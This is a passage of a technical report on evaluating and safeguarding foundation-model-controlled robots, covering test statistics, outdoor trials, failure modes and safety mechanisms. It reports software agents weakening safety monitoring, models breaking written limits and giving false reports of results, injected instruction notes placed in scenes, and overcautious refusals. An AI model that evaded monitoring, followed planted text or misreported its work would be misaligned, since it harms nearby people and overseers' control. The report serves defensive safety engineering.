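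Most of this evidence came after the cars were already carrying passengers, so Waymo could not have used it to decide whether to start. A team with a new farm robot is in a harder position, since it may have a few hundred hours of trials and no good figures on how often people have accidents doing the same job.

### What can stand in for hours?

Teams use several methods to learn more from each hour of outdoor testing, or to replace some of those hours. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed such methods for cars and found that all of them had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

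Simulation can supply millions of runs, including ones too dangerous to try in the field. For these runs to count as evidence, the team has to repeat some of them in the field and compare the results. The rule of three also applies to this comparison. If the simulator predicts the outcome correctly in 60 field runs out of 60, it could still be wrong in 1 run out of 20, so a million simulated runs without an accident do not show a failure rate of one in a million. Chur and colleagues name friction, the bending of materials and sensor noise among the sources of simulator error. The main objection is that a team can check the simulator only against field data, which is missing for the conditions where the team most needs the simulator.

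Designed experiments save time by creating rare conditions. A team that waits for fog may get two foggy runs in a hundred, but with a fog machine it can do 50 in a week. To turn the results into an overall failure rate, the team must know how common each condition will be in later use. A robot that fails in 10 per cent of foggy runs and 0.1 per cent of clear ones fails in 0.3 per cent of all runs if 2 per cent are foggy, but in 2.1 per cent if 20 per cent are. The share of runs in each condition is often a guess, and the experiment cannot show the effect of a condition that nobody thought to vary.

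In a deliberate search for failures, testers, or a program that learns from each run, look for the combination of speed, light and obstacles most likely to make the robot fail. This finds faults quickly but does not show how often those faults will cause failures in normal use. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of those prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that appears every five years prevents ten times as many. Ordinary driving tends to reveal first the faults that cause failures most often. It is also hard to know when to stop searching, because a team that finds no more failures may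 only have run out of ideas for new tests.

Causing failures on purpose, known as fault injection, can save a lot of testing time when a safeguard rarely has to act. Suppose a camera runs for 300 hours without failing, which supports a limit of one failure per 100 hours. Suppose also that the robot stops safely in all 60 injected failures, which supports a limit of one missed failure in 20. Together, these results support a limit of about one dangerous camera failure in 2,000 hours. Testing that limit directly would take 6,000 hours without a dangerous failure. (The combined confidence is nearer 90 per cent than 95, because either limit could be wrong.) However, real faults may differ from injected ones. A robot that stops when its camera goes dark may keep driving when the picture freezes, since a frozen picture still looks normal.

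### Counting what the team already knew

A Bayesian estimate combines the trial result with a prior, which is what the assessor believed about the failure rate beforehand. For example, suppose a robot's failure rate is either 0.001 or 0.02 per hour. The chance of 100 hours without a failure is 90 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher one. Assessors with different priors can draw very different conclusions from the same clean trial.

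| Belief that the robot is good, before the trial | After 100 clean hours |
|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 10% | 43% |

An optimistic developer can therefore get a reassuring answer from very little testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) propose a more cautious calculation in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only a limited belief before testing, such as 90 per cent confidence that the cars meet their safety target, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with that belief. If the target is to be 100 times safer than human drivers, an assessor with 90 per cent confidence needs 69 million miles without a death to show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With only 10 per cent confidence beforehand, the assessor needs 476 million.

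The method can also estimate how many more miles an update requires. Suppose the old version has driven those 69 million miles. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

The required test mileage becomes practical for robots with less demanding targets. Zhao, Salako and colleagues give the example of at most one failure per 1,000 miles, which could suit farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas. With strong prior evidence, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support that claim, while Kalra and Paddock's method needs two to three times as many.

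But somebody still has to justify the 90 per cent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. That may work for a simple emergency stop, but a new kind of robot has no such history.

### A safe test and a safe robot

People sometimes use a clean record to argue both that the test was safe and that the robot is safe to use elsewhere, but either can be true without the other. If a drone crashes five times in 300 hours over ground the team has cleared and wetted against fire, the test may have been very safe, but the drone is not ready to fly over a town. If another drone flies over spectators for 300 hours without a fault, nobody gets hurt, but the test was badly run.

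A test without injuries is weak evidence of safety by itself, because the team may have been lucky. Luck apparently prevented injuries when Anduril's Ghost X crashed near soldiers in Germany. To show that a test was safe, a team needs evidence that its safeguards worked. It should record whether the cleared area stayed empty, whether the emergency stop worked each time and how close anyone came to harm.

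To show that a robot will be safe elsewhere, the team has to discount the protection from any safeguard that will be missing there. Kalra and Paddock note that test cars almost always had a trained operator ready to take over, so an accident-free record reflected the performance of both the car and the operator. Suppose a safety operator took over six times in 300 accident-free hours, and the team finds by replaying the logs that three of those takeovers prevented a collision. For a robot that will work without an operator, those three count as failures, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.01 to 0.026 per hour.

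A clean trial is better evidence for a small next step than for general release. If the failure rate is at the limit of 0.01 per hour, the robot has about a 10 per cent chance of failing in the next 10 hours under the same conditions, but a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in the next 300. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that builds on this idea by having the developer extend use in stages, with safe operation in each stage providing evidence for a limited period ahead. A team with 300 clean hours on dry grass could reasonably plan a few hours on wet grass next, with the field still empty and someone still holding the emergency stop.

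## How do robots run by foundation models behave and fail?

A foundation-model robot takes its plans or movements from a large general-purpose model trained on text, images or robot data. In published outdoor trials, such robots completed most of their short missions. Most of the problems that stopped them also affect older robots: lost radio links, drifting position estimates and missed obstacles. They can also fail in newer ways, such as carrying out a sensible plan in the wrong place.

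### Three designs

Suppose a small wheeled robot at the edge of a farm receives the instruction "inspect the far gate and come back". The robot can turn this instruction into wheel movements in three ways.

- Planner with fixed skills: instruction and map → language model → list of skills → check → navigation software → wheels
- Vision-language-action model: instruction and camera image → model → next movement → wheels, repeated several times a second
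- Combined design: instruction → planning model → short task → vision-language-action model → requested movement → conventional controller → wheels

A planner works from a written map that lists places and the routes between them. For the farm robot, it might choose four skills: drive to the far gate, inspect it, drive back and report. Engineers have already written and tested the software for each skill, so the model only picks the skills and fills in the places. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera et al., 2025) describes one such planner, SPINE. Before the robot moves, a separate program rejects any step the robot cannot carry out, such as driving to a place with no known route, and sends the reason to the language model. If the gate is not on the map, the model can call an exploration skill.

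A vision-language-action model combines image recognition, language processing and control of movement, as The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* explains. From the instruction and the latest image, it might output "forward at 0.8 metres per second, turning slightly left", then repeat this a moment later with a new image. It doesn't have to write a plan first, so there may be no plan to read before the robot moves.

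A model that is given only the current image also cannot tell, halfway along the track, whether the robot has already been to the gate. A record of past steps can help. In a simulated test described in 新智元's Chinese news report *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, GPT-6 Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts tried when it had such a record, but in only two without it. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed action.

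In the combined design, the planning model keeps track of the mission and gives the vision-language-action model one short task at a time, such as "follow the track to the gate". That model turns the task and the camera image into a requested speed and direction. The conventional controller converts the request into wheel speeds and can brake if a laser scanner detects an obstacle. Many humanoid robots already pair a planning model with a vision-language-action model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026).

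How a foundation model controls a robot strongly affects its performance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Limiting a model to a few predefined skills can also reduce its performance. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed laboratory robot. When the model steered the arms using camera images, it succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts at a hard object-selection test, compared with 30 per cent for conventional control software. When it chose from fixed movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25 per cent of attempts at an easier test.

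Fixed skills are probably enough for the farm robot, because it only has to drive somewhere and look. They would be a poor choice if it also had to open an unfamiliar latch. Combining models does not guarantee success either. GPT-6 Astra and a learned movement model together scored 48 per cent on part of a manipulation benchmark, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Exploration systématique des capacités de GPT-6 Astra comme politiques incarnées* (2026).

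### Outdoor trials

Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran SPINE on a small wheeled robot in an urban office park, a semi-urban area and a rural area. They deliberately left details out of the mission descriptions, so the language model had to work out some of the steps itself. The robot completed 12 of 14 missions.

| Missions | Average distance | Completed | Problems |
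|---|---|---|---|
| 3 attempts at the longest mission | 1,200 m | 1 | Position drift and lost communications |
| 2 shorter missions | 164 m and 219 m | 2, after a person briefly took over | Missed obstacles |
| 9 attempts at five other missions | 132 to 450 m | 9 | None reported |

The overall success rate was 86 per cent, but it was much lower for long missions than for short ones. If the far gate is 600 metres away, the round trip is as long as the mission that failed in two of three attempts. If the two missions in which a person had to take over count as failures, the robot succeeded in 10 of 14. If the average distances include the failed attempts, the robot travelled about 6.4 kilometres, with an average of one failure or takeover every 1.6 kilometres.

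The planning model was GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. A newer model would probably plan better, but that might not have prevented any of the four problems in the table. They arose in the radio link, the position estimate and the obstacle detection, which conventional robots also need.

The team also flew a drone over the office park, with a much smaller language model on board so that it could plan without a radio link. The model could only choose skills such as flying to a place and inspecting it. The drone flew to whichever location on a prepared list was closest to the request, and its map included a geofence. It carried out three of four missions correctly at the first attempt, but in the other it confused the northern car park with the southern one.

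These safeguards limited the effects of a bad plan. The model could not create new manoeuvres, and on the ground robot, conventional software detected obstacles and planned the path while a person stood ready to take over. The trials therefore show how well the whole system worked, but they are much weaker evidence of what the language models would have done with direct control of the motors.

Few other teams have published outdoor results in comparable detail, particularly for legged robots and military trials. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory helped fund the Pennsylvania work, but the robots were not carrying out military missions. The X-62A fighter's 2023 dogfights offer little evidence about foundation models, because engineers had trained its AI specifically for air combat. Outdoor success rates are also hard to compare, because "go to the gate" might mean crossing 50 metres of tarmac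 in one team's test and a kilometre of mud in another's. Ravichandran and colleagues know of no standard test for robots that receive a mission in ordinary language and have to cover a lot of rough ground.

### Results from factories, laboratories and simulators

Google DeepMind announced its latest vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this type. In a trial on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the right order. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One model kept track of the work, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the robot's arms and hands.

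DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, so the strength of this evidence is unclear. A production line also has steady light, a level floor and the same brackets every day. Results were less even in DeepMind's own tests on more varied tasks. The model closed a toolbox in 93 per cent of attempts, took down a hanging cup in 75 per cent and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 per cent, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The previous model scored 0, 29 and 0 per cent on the same tasks.

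General-purpose language models are improving quickly at controlling robots. The robotics company XDOF tests models by repeating each of 16 tasks 30 times on real two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done in this test. In Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models rank first and second on an index of robot control, ahead of models designed for robots. But Playground also found that the robots were still slow and most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

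The most relevant result for the far gate comes from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), in which language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. For each task, a model gets five practice runs, keeps its notes and code, and then faces ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing the packages along the way. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model put any laundry into the washing machine.

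Walking to a goal thus seems to be the easy part, at least on a simulated floor. An outdoor robot must also handle mud, glare and gaps in the radio signal.

### Failures that older robots share

Robots can misread a scene with or without a foundation model. Uber's test car in Tempe, which did not use one, repeatedly changed its classification of a pedestrian. Foundation models recognise far more kinds of object than older software, but they still make mistakes that a person would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, errors of visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path in an image was the most common cause, at 31 per cent of wrong answers, and miscounting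 objects caused 23 per cent. An AI judge assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models' vision, using 2,876 questions that are easy for people.

Neither test involved a robot, which could move and look again. But similar errors would matter at the gate, where the robot may have to judge whether someone is in front of the gate or behind it. More reasoning may not help much. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score for consistently correct answers fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical questions but by only 3 on visual ones.

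Outdoor images can also be worse than those in such tests. In the simulated test that 新智元 describes, noise and partly blocked lenses lowered the scores of all four language models. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell almost four times as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, so a team cannot assume that two models with similar scores on clear images will perform equally well with a muddy lens.

A robot's instructions can cause its model to misidentify objects. When Ravichandran and colleagues asked their system to look for roadworks, its image-recognition model labelled ordinary cars as construction vehicles, a building as a safety barrier and a puddle as a construction worker. Older detectors with a fixed list of objects also make mistakes, but those mistakes do not depend on the wording of the mission.

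Lost communications are another old problem that foundation models can make worse. An older autonomous robot that loses its link to its operator can usually keep navigating, but a robot that relies on a remote model also loses its planner. The Pennsylvania team placed radio relays around the course and connected them to the internet by mobile network or satellite to maintain access to GPT-4o, but lost communications still contributed to the failures on the longest mission.

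A model on board avoids this problem, but it must be small enough to run on the robot's computer. Ravichandran and colleagues trained a small model to imitate GPT-4o and tested both on 11 planning tasks. GPT-4o planned all of them correctly, the trained small model 73 per cent, and the small model without this training 9 per cent. The trained model also struggled when the map changed during a mission, which is common outdoors. A team may therefore have to choose between weaker planning on board and the risk of losing contact with a better remote model.

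A working link can still be too slow. If a remote model takes 3 seconds to respond, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 6 metres on its previous instruction, so it needs a faster system on board to avoid obstacles. Toropov had to adjust for the delay even with a stationary robot. In one part of the simulated test that 新智元 describes, GPT-6 Astra averaged 16.7 planning decisions and 32.5 minutes, or almost two minutes per decision, including the movements. When the researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the averages rose to 35.6 decisions and 58 minutes. A ground robot can stand still while the model works, but many small drones would run out of battery before it finished.

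Some failures involve the robot's body more than language. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, used six language models, including GPT-5, to control a small wheeled robot indoors. DIGITIMES reported in November 2025 that the failures included misjudging the terrain, falling down stairs and not recognising that the robot had wheels. A conventional robot can also fall down stairs, but its engineers enter the size and type of its wheels as fixed values, so its navigation software always has this information.

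### Failures that are new

An older robot goes to coordinates stored in a file, which a person can check for errors before the run. A foundation-model robot interprets its instructions itself, so it can still make a wrong plan when the instructions are correct. When the Pennsylvania drone confused the two car parks, its plan was otherwise sensible. The drone could reach the southern car park, so a reachability check would not have caught the mistake.

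In a reasoning task, Ravichandran and colleagues asked three models to send a robot to places that a drone could not see. GPT-4o chose the inside of a building and an area under trees. The trained small model chose both of those but wrongly added an open field, which a drone can see. Its plan looked reasonable at first glance, so a busy supervisor would find the error harder to notice than an impossible step.

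Models may also replace an unusual request with a more familiar one. In 8 per cent of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. A robot that made a similar mistake might drive up to a gate after its operator had told it to stop 20 metres short.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can differ from the first even with the same image and instruction. Kelly and colleagues put each question to every model six times and grouped the questions into sets of four close variants. They calculated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. For the five best models this was 86 per cent on average, although they got at least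 96 per cent right on a single try. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

Small error rates add up over a mission. If a robot interprets 50 scenes on its way to the gate and back, and reads each one correctly 98 per cent of the time, it has a 36 per cent chance of reading all 50 correctly, assuming the errors are independent (0.98⁵⁰). The chance of completing a real trip is higher, because many misreadings do no harm and some errors recur in the same few scenes. But one successful trip is still weak evidence that the next will succeed.

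A robot's success at one gate is also weak evidence that it will succeed at a similar gate. In one set of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models answered the same variant wrongly, though nobody had intended it to be harder, while the other three variants caused few errors. Older robots also behave inconsistently outdoors, because light and dust change from run to run, but engineers can usually reproduce a decision made by conventional planning software by feeding it the same recorded data.

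A robot run by a foundation model may also give fluent but incorrect reports of its results. When the Pennsylvania team had a robot look for injured people, a small vision model described blood on a person but then classified the person as uninjured. A model ten times as large correctly classified the person as injured. Kelly and colleagues found a similar contradiction in simple text tasks. In 42 of 132 failures to carry out a short procedure, the model reached the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

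These experiments show that a robot's report can contradict the model's own observations, but they do not measure how often a robot claims to have finished a job that it has not done. An older robot can also send a false "task complete" signal, for example when a sensor sticks, but a written report such as "the gate is closed and undamaged" sounds as if somebody has looked. Test organisers avoid relying on such reports. Artificial Analysis counts a dish as loaded only if it is resting in the rack, and XDOF has people label failed grasps and collisions. For the farm robot, a photograph of the gate with a recorded position would be better evidence than a written statement.

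The last new problem is that a robot that can read may act on words that did not come from its operator. One of XDOF's tasks requires the robot to find and follow an instruction on a red sticky note. This skill is useful when the operator wrote the note, but it could also lead a robot to act on a notice that somebody else put at the gate, by accident or on purpose. Older robots have a narrower version of this weakness. For example, the drone that lands on a printed marker might land on any copy of that marker, but it would ignore a written sentence.

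People can also mislead a foundation-model robot deliberately. DIGITIMES reported that testers could trick language models in robots into revealing sensitive information. DeepMind has published a set of several hundred harmful requests for robots, disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier DeepMind robotics model. The score does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the robot's arms. Someone who could make 200 independent attempts, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The test covers requests made to the robot and does not measure how the model would respond to text that the robot came across in a field.

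## Which safeguards still work for foundation-model robots?

Locked gates, speed limiters and independent emergency stops work much the same way whatever software controls a robot. Safeguards that depend on people predicting or understanding the robot's decisions become weaker when a foundation model makes those decisions.

Suppose a team wants to test a four-legged robot in a field beside a public footpath. The robot weighs 40 kilograms and carries an arm, a gripper and a bag. Its operator types "clear the litter from this field". A planning model on a remote server chooses what to pick up, a vision-language-action model moves the arm, and a conventional controller keeps the robot balanced.

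| Safeguard | Does it depend on knowing how the models decide? | Effect on the litter robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared area | No | Keeps people out of reach, whatever the robot picks up |
| Speed and force limits | No, if the models cannot change them | Limit how hard it can hit or squeeze |
| Independent emergency stop | No, but the robot needs a safe way to stop | Works, though the robot may fall over |
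| Geofence | No | Keeps it off the footpath, but not away from a lost phone in the grass |
| Runtime assurance | Not for distance and speed | Can stop it before it reaches a person, but cannot tell litter from belongings |
| Hazard analysis | Largely | Nobody can list everything it might find |
| Safety operator | Partly | A wrong choice may look like a right one |
| Earlier test results | Yes | A model update can make them out of date overnight |

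### Limits on the robot's body

The team can work out how far to keep people from the robot without knowing anything about the models. If a limiter holds the walking speed to 1.5 metres per second, the margin on level ground is about 7 metres:

- 2 metres for position error;
- 1.5 metres while the operator takes one second to react;
- 1.5 metres while the robot slows to a halt over two seconds;
- 1 metre for the reach of the arm;
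- 1 metre for a bottle that the arm throws.

Ignoring air resistance, the farthest an arm can throw an object from height *h* at speed *v* is:

distance = (*v* / *g*) × √(*v*² + 2*gh*)

If the gripper moves over the ground at no more than 2 metres per second and releases the bottle 1 metre up, the bottle lands within 1 metre. At 5 metres per second, it could travel 3.4 metres. The margin is the same whether the release is a planned throw or an accident. The robot also hits harder when it moves faster. Its kinetic energy rises from 45 joules at 1.5 metres per second to 180 joules at 3 metres per second.

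These figures hold only if the models cannot change the limits. The motor controllers or a separate computer should enforce the speed limit, and the planning model should have no function that changes it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its software agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring after treating routine instructions as permission. The litter robot's models should therefore be unable to edit its boundary file, alarm thresholds or logs.

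Writing a limit into the prompt is not enough to make a model follow it. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave foundation models a picture and a written limit, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asked them to point to objects the robot could handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Newer models probably do better, but a motor controller can enforce a limit without having to interpret it.

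Teams also need an emergency stop that works without the model, though they can use the model's ability to stop for people as an extra layer. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work only when the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model's documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for work in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

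### A robot that cannot simply freeze

When the power is cut, a wheeled robot rolls to a halt, but a walking robot collapses. If the 40-kilogram litter robot drops half a metre, it releases about 200 joules, more than four times its kinetic energy at walking speed. On a slope, it might then slide towards the footpath.

A better stop has two stages. Pressing the button first makes the balance controller halt the legs and lower the body, and a separate timer cuts the power two seconds later. If the balance controller has failed, the robot falls but still stops. The balance controller must be able to do this without the planning model or the radio link. The robot may still come down up to one body length away, so anyone following it should stay farther back than that.

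The arm needs its own stop rule because a gripper that freezes on someone's fingers keeps squeezing, while one that opens may drop a broken bottle on someone's foot. A low force limit and a handle that opens the gripper without power address both dangers better than a single automatic response. The team should test the stop while the robot is mid-stride on the steepest part of the field, with a full bag and an object in the gripper, because a test on a level floor with an empty gripper would miss the difficult cases.

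### Picking up the wrong thing

None of these limits stops the robot from throwing away the wrong object. A walker may lose a phone in the grass, or a family may leave flowers where somebody died. The robot could put either in its bag without leaving its geofence or exceeding its speed and force limits. In tests reported in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026), a robotic arm controlled by Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water. A monitor that checked only for collisions could have allowed this movement.

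Hazard analysis is also difficult when the instruction is open-ended. If the robot may meet 200 kinds of object in ten sorts of surroundings, and can do five things with each, there are 10,000 combinations. The team can shorten the list by starting from outcomes, as test ranges do when they do not know the causes. To guard against a fire in the bag, for example, the team can use a metal bin with a lid, which helps whether the cause is a cigarette, a smouldering barbecue or a damaged battery. But this method only covers outcomes the team thinks to list, and few engineers would think to list the robot removing a memorial.

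A safety operator may be unable to help when a robot misidentifies an object, because its movements look the same as when it is right. From 7 metres away, a robot picking up a carrier bag of rubbish looks just like one picking up a bag with somebody's lunch inside, so even an alert operator with a thumb on the stop button would have no reason to press it. The team can make such errors reversible by having the robot put everything it collects in an open tray for a person to check, but this would not help if the robot crushed something.

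The supplier of the remote model may also update it, which would reset the count of clean hours even though nothing on the robot had changed. The team can ask the supplier for a fixed version. If it cannot get one, it can send the model the same stored images every morning, several times each because answers vary, and compare the results from day to day. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes testing software that took 3 to 8 hours to evaluate each additional model on robot arms. A team could therefore repeat a short set of bench tests within a day of an update, but it could not replace hundreds of outdoor hours that quickly.

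### Can a team write every harm as a limit?

The Department of Defense argues that runtime assurance can supervise any compatible algorithm. A monitor that measures the litter robot's speed and distance from the footpath can stop the robot whether a misread instruction, a software fault or a misleading sign sent it toward the path. The stop monitor that Benjumea and colleagues verified for a nuclear inspection robot is based on the same reasoning.

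Zhu and colleagues object that such methods address only hazards that engineers can specify in advance as limits on the robot's state. Engineers can define a safe set of every position and speed from which the robot can stop before the path, but they can't define one that separates rubbish from belongings, because the same carrier bag in the same place may be rubbish or may belong to someone.

The disagreement depends on how much of a rule's meaning a team can turn into measurements. "Keep flames away from paper" could become a temperature limit, with a heat sensor in the gripper. "Do not alarm walkers" could become a distance and a speed. But a rule about phones or flowers requires a way to recognise them, usually another learned model, perhaps using the same muddy camera. The monitor is only as reliable as that model. Benjumea and colleagues recommend their design for bounded, structured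 places with well-defined hazards. The field is bounded, but its hazards are not well defined because they depend on what people have left there.

Developers already use both approaches. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about the meaning of an action, layered on top of separate low-level systems such as collision avoidance. In a trial in an empty field, limits on position, speed and force could prevent nearly all serious injuries, because nobody is close enough for a wrong choice to hurt them. Those limits would not justify letting the robot hand things to walkers, who would be close enough to be hurt.

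### Can the models recognise danger?

If engineers cannot list every hazard, the model has to recognise some of them. The ASIMOV benchmarks test whether it can. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the earliest of these, in which GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about 90 per cent on questions based on injuries that hospitals had reported.

Jindal and colleagues made a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, with 319 written scenes, 287 short videos and 164 pictures paired with limits. On average, the leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenes. On video, accuracy was 27 percentage points lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5. The best score for judging how a proposed action would affect the danger was 74 per cent. A robot needs to do both tasks well because it must watch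 a changing scene and judge its own next move.

The models also had to identify the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of videos. The litter robot walks 75 centimetres in half a second, so an error of that size could use up most of a small safety margin. Smaller models, which can run on a robot without a radio link, generally scored lower than large ones.

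In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) calls the company's new planning model its safest so far at following safety limits and detecting people. But the survey *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no benchmark that times the whole safety response on a real robot. The litter team could measure that time by pulling a toy dog on a string towards the gripper and filming how long the arm takes to stop.

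Refusal tests are less relevant to this robot, because "clear the litter" is a harmless request and the danger lies in how the robot carries it out. *Inspect Robots* gave six models control of robot arms and four unsafe instructions. Four of the models usually refused to mutilate a human-shaped object. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11 per cent of tasks that it should have refused, but in 32 per cent of acceptable tasks that could be done unsafely, such as by carrying a drink over a laptop. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 15 and 52 per cent.

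*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour, and that a good score does not certify a whole system or authorise a particular robot to work at a particular site.

### Reviewing each action before it happens

Zhu and colleagues also built LEASH, a safeguard in which a second model reviews the planner's decisions. The second model checks the instruction before the robot starts and each proposed action before the robot moves, then checks again just before the gripper opens or pours. Each time, it gives a safety score based on the current camera images. If the score is too low, the software blocks the action and the planner must suggest another. Both models receive the same 13 safety rules.

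The researchers tested LEASH three times on each of 92 simulated tasks and once on each of 13 tabletop tasks with a real arm. They counted a run as harmful if it caused damage or probably would have without intervention, as when the arm carried a knife over a hand.

| Planning model | Harmful runs in simulation, without and with LEASH | Harmful runs out of 13 on the real arm, without and with LEASH |
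|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 5 → 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 2 → 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 → 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 → 5 |

The reduction is large, and the reviews made a typical run with the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol planners only about 4 seconds longer. But thirteen runs without harm are compatible with a harm rate of about one in five. Also, the planners without LEASH did not receive the safety rules, so the results do not show how much the reviews added beyond the rules. If most of the benefit came from the rules, the litter team could get it by writing a better prompt.

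In simulation, the check on instructions missed about half of the unsafe ones. This caused no harm with the two strongest GPT planners, because they refused the ones it missed. In each set of 846 to 2,288 later actions that the reviewer approved for those planners, at most 2 were unsafe. Zhu and colleagues could not count false alarms at this stage, because nobody can see what a blocked action would have done, but there are signs of them. On tasks that required the robot to remember earlier instructions, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, but its rate of safe completion fell from 67 to 49 per cent with LEASH.

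Sudden events remained a problem for one planner. When a hand or a pet appeared in the robot's way, Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 18 per cent of simulated runs without LEASH and 20 per cent with it. Dogs in fields run up to things, so the litter robot needs a fast distance check as well as a reviewer. GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 also moved the arm erratically and hit the table. Speed and force limits would reduce that danger more directly than reviewing what an action means.

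On the real arm, the four better planners were instead too cautious near people. None of them safely completed a task that involved moving a cleaver around a hand or passing someone a knife, and in many attempts the arm never began the movement. A litter robot that stops whenever someone walks past is safe, but an operator who has to restart it repeatedly may be tempted to turn off the automatic stop.

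Litter also has printed text on it, which a planner might mistake for instructions. Zhu and colleagues placed notes in the scene with instructions to hand over a knife or drop a power bank in water. GPT-6 Astra followed none of them, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed one in 36 simulated runs without LEASH.

### Detecting failure early

A failure detector looks for signs that a vision-language-action model is about to fail. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that is a small neural network reading the larger model's internal signals. At every step, it gives a failure score and a likely type of failure, such as a missed grasp. The researchers trained it on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, so that it would learn the warning signs. It takes about a tenth of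 a millisecond per step on a graphics processor.

They set two targets together, one for false alarms and one for catching failures in time. They trained and calibrated the detector 14 times in simulation, on different data selections. In 4 to 7 of the 14 cases, the method could not certify that the detector would meet both targets, even when the limit allowed false alarms in 15 to 50 per cent of successful attempts. When it could certify the detector, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, depending on the targets set, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of cases and the target for catching failures held in 57 to 90 per cent.

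The detector did worse on a real robot arm. It scored 48 on familiar tasks and 26 on new ones, on a scale where 100 means catching every failure in time without false alarms. Random alarms would score roughly 20.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on how often the robot fails:

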